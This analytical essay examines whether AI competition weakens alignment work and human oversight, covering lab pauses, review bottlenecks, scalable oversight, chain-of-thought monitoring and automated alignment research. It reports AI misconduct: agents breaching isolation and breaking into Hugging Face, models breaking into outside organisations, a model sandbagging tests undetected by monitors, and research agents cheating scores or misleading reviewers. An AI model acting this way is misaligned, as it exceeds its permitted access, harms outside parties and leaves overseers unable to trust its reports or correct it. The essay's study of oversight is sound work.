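On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Most of this was talk. Anthropic took a more useful step by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match it. If the evaluators can report what they find, companies will find it harder to race in secret.

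Besides endorsing the essay, Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But they list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

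By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there had been no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel that proposed mandatory audits and government power to block dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. UA.News describes a concern at OpenAI that, without shared rules, more careful companies will lose to rivals that ignore the risks.

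Axios also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of this reporting and said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

Critics see other motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. That motive could explain why a large company would ask for regulation, but not why it would delay its own model by six weeks while its rivals were free to continue.

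Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, has a financial explanation that also covers the delay. Each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would save developers money and make it easier for investors to see how they will become profitable. If he is right, restraint costs developers less than the theory assumes, at least when rivals slow down too. Jensen Huang disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but he has a commercial interest in the matter, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips and would get fewer orders if developers built fewer new models.

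### Whether restraint was punished

In the months after the pauses, there was no visible loss of revenue, customers, investors or place in the rankings. A company that pauses should suffer at least one of these losses if restraint hurts a company competitively.

In August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was close to $70 billion. At face value, these figures mean that revenue grew by about three quarters in less than seven weeks, while OpenAI was restricting its training. Growth that fast is suspicious, and the two reports may have measured different things. The same day as the Axios report, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

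OpenAI fell in the rankings, but this doesn't show that its pauses were responsible. On 7 September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place, with 53 points, on an index of test results compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic had also paused some of its training, in August. The index covers models that customers can use, so a company can fall behind on it while its internal models are ahead.

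Anthropic's share price rose 16% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to UA.News. The shares had earlier fallen below their initial price of $83. Investors may have approved of the delay or thought it too short to matter. A brokerage also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index, and either could have raised the price.

These pauses were probably too short to have a measurable effect, even if the theory is right. In the earlier example based on *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a year of progress raises a company's profit by 30%. A company that falls two weeks behind would lose about 1.2% of its profit, and one that falls six weeks behind would lose about 3.5%. Changes that small can't be detected with revenue estimates that differ by tens of billions of dollars.

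Several developers also held back at about the same time. The theory is about a company that slows down while its rivals continue, so these cases don't show how much that company would lose.

The effects of the pause may come later, since a model that starts pre-training in January instead of November will reach customers later in 2027. UA.News cites a warning from Yahoo Finance that a longer pause could affect Anthropic's business in the second half of that year. But if a developer had kept training as usual after its agents broke into another company, it might have suffered a worse incident and lost more customers than it would have lost through the delay.

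The companies that paused were also among the richest and most advanced in the industry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead, so one would expect these companies to show restraint even under harsh competition. A weaker developer that expected a pause to ruin it would have kept going, and its decision would have gone unrecorded. Companies also announce pauses more readily than they disclose skipped tests.

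A better test would be a developer stopping for several months, without an incident forcing it to, while its closest rivals continued at full speed. If Anthropic extends its delay well beyond January and others don't follow, that will be the closest case so far.

### What companies spend on alignment

The most direct test of the theory would be to track each company's spending on alignment as competition grew. Frontier developers don't publish comparable figures for the money, staff or computing power they use for alignment, so outsiders have to rely on partial information.

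OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches. That percentage has a different base from the similar share OpenAI promised in 2023. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power depends on how much of that total the monitored work uses, which OpenAI has not published. If the monitored work uses half, monitoring takes the equivalent of 10% of the total, and if it uses a twentieth, monitoring takes 1%. Monitoring also catches bad behaviour without making the models better aligned, so the figure doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on alignment research.

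The best recent information about staff comes from Anthropic. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to teams responsible for safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and that the company was moving more than 100 others. Calculating the share of technical staff on these teams would require the size of the whole technical staff and of the safety teams before the moves. The categories also cover more than alignment. For example, protecting a model from theft is valuable but doesn't make the model do what people intend.

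Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the company's roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more powerful systems had left. This was one person's count, and other teams may have taken over some of the work.

Delaying a release for safety testing is easier to observe than the staff or computing power assigned to safety, and it may be the largest cost. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, postponing it by six weeks costs about $1.2 billion in revenue. Moving 150 engineers to safety work, at $1 million each, costs $150 million a year. A company under pressure would therefore save more by shortening its tests than by dismissing its safety team, so keeping the team the same size would not prove that it had resisted the pressure.

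The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which independent experts grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that matches or surpasses people.

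The grades don't fit a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did slightly better than in the July edition, and companies in the same market received very different grades. If care were a serious handicap, the most careful companies should have fallen behind, but they were among the most capable. Their success may instead explain their care, since a company with a lead and plenty of money can more easily invest in safety work.

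The index mostly reflects published policies, test results and the reviewers' judgement of them, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without spending more. The December grades also came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before any of the 2026 pauses.

In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published sensitive internal figures on how heavily its researchers rely on AI coding agents. The Next Web reports that the company thinks such disclosure should eventually be mandatory. If developers also reported each year the share of their computing power spent on alignment research, outsiders could see whether it fell as competition increased.

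## Whether people can check what AI systems decide

The argument's fourth premise is that people cannot catch the faults that result when companies skip alignment work. Catching them requires human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, approve, stop and correct what AI systems do. An overseer can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a bank customer who disputes a fraudulent payment the next morning corrects it without having had the chance to approve or stop it.

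Oversight can fail because decisions come too fast, because there are too many of them, or because nobody can follow the reasons behind them, and the remedies differ. A trading program can send thousands of orders before a person has read the first one, so hiring more reviewers doesn't help, and the company has to slow the program down or give it automatic limits. If 10,000 programs each write one report an hour, one person can keep up with any single program, and enough people could keep up with them all. But if a model rejects a loan application after weighing thousands of weak statistical clues, a loan officer may not be able to find out why, even with more staff and time.

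People can still correct a fast decision afterwards if its effects are reversible. They can also switch off a system whose reasons they don't understand, though they may not know when to.

### The arithmetic of volume

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose each agent takes 20 actions an hour that are important enough to check, and 1,000 reviewers each check 30 actions an hour. The agents would take 600,000 such actions an hour, and the reviewers would check 30,000 of them, or 5%. Checking all of them would take 20,000 reviewers.

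Randomly checking 5% of actions works well against habitual corner-cutting but badly against a single disastrous act. If an agent does something harmful once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If agents repeat the same fault 50 times, there is a 92% chance that a reviewer will see at least one case. Reviewers can do better by checking the riskiest actions first, if they can tell which those are. But they have only two minutes for each action, and if they recognise half the faults they look at, the chance of catching the single harmful act falls to 2.5%.

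People who work with agents already ration their attention. OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users approve fewer steps by hand than new users, but they interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps rather than 5%. Among developers who connect Claude to their own software, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where mistakes are probably harder to find.

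### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them.

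By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI use probably doesn't explain all of the increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from adopting and using AI at about 46%. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
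|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes with no human reviewer grew faster than their percentage did. At the start, 11 of every 100 changes had no human reviewer. If volume roughly tripled over the same period, to 310 changes for every original 100, then 99 would have had no human reviewer, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment would also have risen, from 39 to about 65, so people would have been reviewing more than before but falling further behind the total.

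The usual quality measures changed little. The merge rate, the share of proposed changes that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share that undid an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

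Merge and revert rates are poor evidence that the lighter review caught as many faults as the old one. The merge rate would stay high even if reviewers approved everything without reading it. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so a change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn more by planting known faults in proposed changes and counting how many its reviewers find.

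Human review has also failed to keep pace with the amount of code in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on other changes. Together, these figures roughly imply that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly, which suggests that reviewers had a nearly fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code.

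Studies disagree about how people treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the projects it examined accepted agents' changes faster than human ones, but changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same person. Reviewers who look at AI-written code seem to take it seriously, so the main shortage in code review is probably reviewers' time.

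AI developers have the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, that has already happened at Anthropic.

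Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI systems will likely produce more work than people can check long before producing work that experts can't understand. If so, the argument's fourth premise could come true earlier than people who worry about superhuman AI expect. The problem would also be easier to fix, because a company can hire more reviewers or produce less, but it can't make an incomprehensible decision clear by spending more money.

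### Checking as the scarce resource

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply the same idea to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to do, the amount of valuable output will depend on how much of that work people can check. If checking falls too far behind, the result is what they call a hollow economy, in which measured output is enormous but little of it is useful to people.

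Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking it. The cost of automating falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programming error may show in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to show, and the reviewer is responsible for the decision in the meantime. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can predict a result without waiting for it.

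Suppose mistakes in a task take two hours to appear and a company will pay up to $80 for a check. A novice who earns $50 an hour and has an experience level of 1 costs $100 per check, which is too much. An expert who earns $120 an hour and has a level of 4 costs $60, so the company hires the expert. If other companies then bid the expert's wage up to $200, the check costs $100 and the company stops checking. It keeps using the AI system, which is still cheaper than a worker.

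Catalini and his co-authors use the word "leak" for the waste and danger this creates. Suppose AI systems do 100 units of work, people check 50 of them, and 10% of the unchecked work goes against what people wanted. The leak is 5 units. If AI work grows to 1,000 units and people can still check only 50, the leak grows to 95, so ten times as much work produces 19 times as much leakage. In the model, AI systems also drift further from people's intentions as the gap widens, which would raise the 10%.

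In this example, however, 905 of the 1,000 units are fine, compared with 95 of the original 100. People are better off unless a bad unit does far more harm than a good one does good. The paper reaches a bleaker result partly because it counts only checked work as productive. That is too strict, since a program nobody has reviewed may still work. The paper's warning is most convincing for tasks where failures take a long time to appear and one failure can outweigh many successes.

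### Loss of skill

Reviewers learn to recognise mistakes largely by doing the work themselves, and AI takes over much of that work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models the long-run level of experience as the share of time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on practice, and experience fades by 10% a year, the level is 4. If automation cuts routine work to 10% of their time, the level eventually falls to 1, and each check costs four times as much at the same wage.

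Half of the decline happens in about seven years. A company that stops hiring junior staff saves money immediately and may not notice any loss of skill until its senior staff begin to retire.

There is still little evidence on how using AI affects people's skills, but some of it is experimental. Bodkin and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading code and finding errors, and were not significantly faster on average. This is evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but it doesn't show that AI erodes skills they already have.

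A medical study comes closer to showing erosion. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before they were used to working with AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

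Experienced people can also fail to use the skills they have. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots trusted an automated system that was wrong and made errors about 55% of the time, even when the information needed to catch the fault was in front of them. The article recommends that people who supervise AI do the work without it regularly, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt responsible for a decision checked the machine more carefully.

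### Deference

People may also stop checking because they would rather let the AI system decide. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It used an AI classifier to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on personal values.

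Severe cases of each kind were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some users asked Claude dozens of times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and apparently sent its words unchanged. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

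Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore encourage deference without meaning to, much as OpenAI encouraged flattery in GPT-4o. Among the conversations that users rated, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings.

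The study covers individual consumer conversations, so it provides less evidence about the workplace than about private life. It mainly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. The researchers also point out that neither deference nor loss of skill is necessarily bad. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver hasn't lost any control over where they go. For oversight, the relevant skills are those people need to notice when an AI system is wrong.

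### Scale and delay in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how much AI systems can do before their developer notices. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. A person reading one message or file a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 29 weeks to read them all.

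But nobody had to read all of them to discover that something was wrong. An alarm triggered by a single message between supposedly isolated agents would have been enough, if it had worked and someone had responded. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that one developer's safeguards were inadequate than that people can't oversee so many agents.

### Overseeing what nobody understands

People already oversee many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin based on its effects on patients for about seventy years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain. Shareholders rely on auditors who examine a sample of a company's transactions. Banks limit how much a customer can withdraw in a day without asking what the money is for. Similar limits, audits and checks on results may be enough to oversee AI systems.

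Each method has a weakness. A limit works only if it applies to something that changes when things go wrong. An audit can miss a rare fault, and results can arrive too late. Researchers can test a medicine on a few thousand people before millions take it, so it is reasonable to judge a medicine by its results, but there is no comparable trial for handing a country's electricity grid to AI.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test whether a company's staff still understand its AI research. Independent experts would choose a piece of research at short notice and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to explain its design and results without help from AI. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. If the staff failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood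 it. If staff lacked adequate understanding of a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If they lacked it for only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme yet.

### The test of automated trading

Well before modern AI, financial markets already relied on programs that trade faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", a leading US share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators later found that a fund's program had been selling a huge number of stock-index futures (contracts on the future value of a share index) at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

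An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nobody at the time knew what had caused the crash. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and economists still argue about it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* presents the crash as an early example of hidden automated risk, but it is just as good an example of people limiting and partly reversing damage they didn't yet understand.

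Within months, American regulators had introduced automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, for many individual shares. These didn't protect Knight Capital, one of the country's largest share traders. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused its system to make more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders. The company lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days. Most of the shares that Knight traded didn't move far enough in price to trigger a circuit breaker. A limit on the company's own orders would have caught the fault almost immediately. Regulators already required brokers to have such controls and later fined Knight because its controls were inadequate.

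Knight also had a warning that its staff could have understood. Before the market opened, its computers sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight would bear nearly all of the loss if its software failed, so its case shows that even a strong commercial incentive to be careful doesn't guarantee good oversight.

Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, they halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to value funds that held the halted shares. But in March 2020, market-wide halts paused trading for 15 minutes on four days, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

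Trading is an unusually easy case for this kind of oversight. Prices reveal many problems within seconds, exchanges can cancel some bad trades, and a market can close for 15 minutes without much harm. If an AI system subtly weakened safety research or chose the wrong design for a bridge, no sudden price drop would reveal it. A hospital or power company that depended on AI might not be able to switch it off even briefly. Trading programs don't look for ways around a circuit breaker, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through a channel that nobody had authorised. Automated trading therefore supports the reply for faults that people can measure quickly and reverse easily, but gives it little support for faults that stay hidden or systems that evade their limits.

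### Why competition removes review

As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the time a job needs. Suppose a company's agent completes a step in 5 minutes, then waits 55 minutes for a person to approve it before starting the next. A rival that skips approval finishes the same steps 12 times as fast. If both companies' agents become ten times faster, each step takes half a minute but the wait is still 55 minutes, so the rival is 111 times as fast. An agent can work on something else while it waits, but the customer doesn't get this job any sooner.

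Review also becomes the main expense. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and checks 30 actions an hour costs $2 per action. If the AI system costs 20 cents per action, review makes up 91% of the total cost, and dropping it would save the company ten times as much as switching to a free AI system. In high-speed trading, where fractions of a second can decide who gets a deal, the delay from having a person approve each order would leave a firm with hardly any deals.

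Oversight can weaken without companies deciding to abandon it. He and colleagues studied a software company that measured success by the number of accepted changes per engineer, so time spent carefully reviewing a colleague's work didn't raise the reviewer's own count. Later, the company began approving some changes automatically. The study shows how pressure for output affected review at one company, but that pressure came from a target set by management, and the researchers didn't examine whether rivals had forced the company to set it.

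Even under competition, a company will keep checks that save it more than they cost, which is most likely when mistakes are expensive, show up quickly and hurt the company itself. It can also replace some human reviewers with AI systems, though that helps only if the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught. Bodkin and colleagues add that the leaders of AI companies have their own reasons to keep track of what their systems are building. But the researchers also see a risk that competitive pressure will lead companies to gradually weaken audits of how much their staff understand, and they consider external rules that bind all competitors the strongest protection.

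Even companies that want experienced human reviewers do better if their competitors train them. Suppose it costs a company $200,000 to train a junior engineer by giving them two years of work that AI could do more cheaply. If the engineer then leaves for a rival that pays $30,000 a year more, the first company has paid to train the rival's reviewer.

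## Whether AI systems can help people oversee other AI systems

People may not have to check everything themselves, because AI systems can do much of the checking. Checking a piece of work is also often easier than doing it. Finding out by hand whether 8,633 is prime takes some effort, but anyone told that it equals 89 × 97 can confirm with one multiplication that it isn't. Scalable oversight means using AI help in this way so that people can judge work they could not judge unaided. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as the field concerned with aligning models that are smarter than people.

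### Critiques, debates and chains

Suppose an AI system prepares a company's accounts from 5,000 entries and reports a profit of $2 million. It has recorded one $3 million sale twice, so the company really lost $1 million. An auditor who has time to check 100 random entries has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of drawing both copies of the sale. A second AI system checks all the entries and flags entries 412 and 3,977 as the same sale. The auditor checks those two and finds the error.

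In a debate, the first system can answer the second system's critique. It might claim that the customer placed two identical orders, and the second system might reply that the warehouse shipped only one. The auditor then has to check only one delivery record. Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones when an equally capable opponent is looking for the weakest point. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people without access to a story answered questions about it correctly 60% of the time unaided, and 88% with the help of a debate between two models that had read it.

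A chain of AI systems extends the idea to systems far more capable than people. A trusted system checks a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next.

These methods work best when a fault has a short proof. If the accounts depended on a forecast of sales ten years ahead, no single entry would settle who was right. The checkers may also share the faults they are looking for. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%.

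### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), or about 9% of the time when *d* is 400.

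The researchers also measured general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They used the trends in each game to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed if the final system were rated 400 points higher than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
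| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. Success falls further as the gap grows.

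Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading. Suppose the gap in general ability is 1,000 points, each side's skill at overseeing or evading rises point for point with its general ability, and an overseer has a 700-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. A single overseer facing the whole gap is then 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. If a chain divides the gap into five steps of 200 points, each overseer is 500 points ahead and succeeds 95% of the time. All five succeed 76% of the time. If overseeing is no easier than evading, the single overseer succeeds only 0.3% of the time, and the chain does even worse because it has more chances to fail.

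Researchers therefore need forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees. Debate partly fits this description, since more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability helped the attacker more because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, though those faults were no harder to spot.

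No one ran a chain in these experiments, so the success rates are extrapolations. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. Engels and colleagues also assume that debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. The exact percentages could change a great deal with newer models and better games, but the point about repeated risk is more reliable. If each new generation of AI brings a 10% chance that oversight fails for good, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven generations.

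### Reading a model's written reasoning

A weaker overseer is more likely to succeed if the stronger system writes down its thinking. Developers call a reasoning model's intermediate steps its chain of thought. A second AI system can scan these steps for signs of cheating or deception, and a written admission of cheating is much easier to recognise than a well-hidden fault in a program. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

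OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra supports that warning. It reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to perform badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without monitors noticing.

OpenAI tested how well models control their own reasoning by giving them problems along with instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to keep a plan out of it.

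The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a similar change. It also found that Astra can do far more than GPT-5.6 Sol without written reasoning. Astra solved half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that rate only on problems that take about 4 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It had little time for its tests and did not check whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

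OpenAI nevertheless judges Astra to be better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. A drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. If two models each misbehave ten times, and a monitor catches eight cases from the first but four from the second, the second looks twice as well behaved. This problem is smaller if the monitor can see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw both caught far more than monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning, although they still sometimes missed something.

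OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor mostly because its reasoning is shorter and less informative. When Astra reasons for longer, most of the difference disappears. Long reasoning takes time and computing power, so a developer that competes on price and speed has a commercial reason to shorten it, even if it would rather keep its models easy to monitor. OpenAI does not say that competition led to Astra's shorter reasoning.

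Competition could also spread designs that are harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other developers might go further even if OpenAI did not.

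### AI systems as alignment researchers

Developers have begun to test whether AI systems can also research how to fix the faults that monitoring finds. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

A month later, Anthropic published a study of a harder problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The study measured how much of the gap the training recovered between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach with perfect supervision. According to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of $18,000. If the weak model scored 60 on a test and the strong one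 could reach 80 with perfect supervision, those results would be scores of about 65 and 79.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could also see what the other four had tried.

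The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with people is uneven. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours them because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

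The models' other abilities probably declined slightly. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A method was disqualified only if the decline was too large to be chance, in practice more than about 11 to 13 points. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse in ability, but not a loss of 10 points, which a company selling the model might notice.

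The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases the agent had trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model could recognise in copies of itself.

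In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment resembles one step of a chain in which each AI system helps align its successor. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, at 158 versus 156 on an index of AI capabilities, so the result doesn't show what would happen across a wide gap.

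The main limit of this research is that the agents need a score they can try to raise, so they cannot work on faults that are too new, rare or subtle for existing tests. Anthropic met this problem when its models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. It added tests for that behaviour only after the harm had happened, though automated researchers could now use them.

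Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed half an hour of training. If a fault appears only when a model works on its own for several days, each attempt to fix it takes days to judge. An agent improving a model's speed or programming ability usually gets a clear result much sooner.

Using several agents may create new problems. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A developer that hands alignment research to a team of agents would need to check the team as well as each member.

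### Why oversight can lose its own tools

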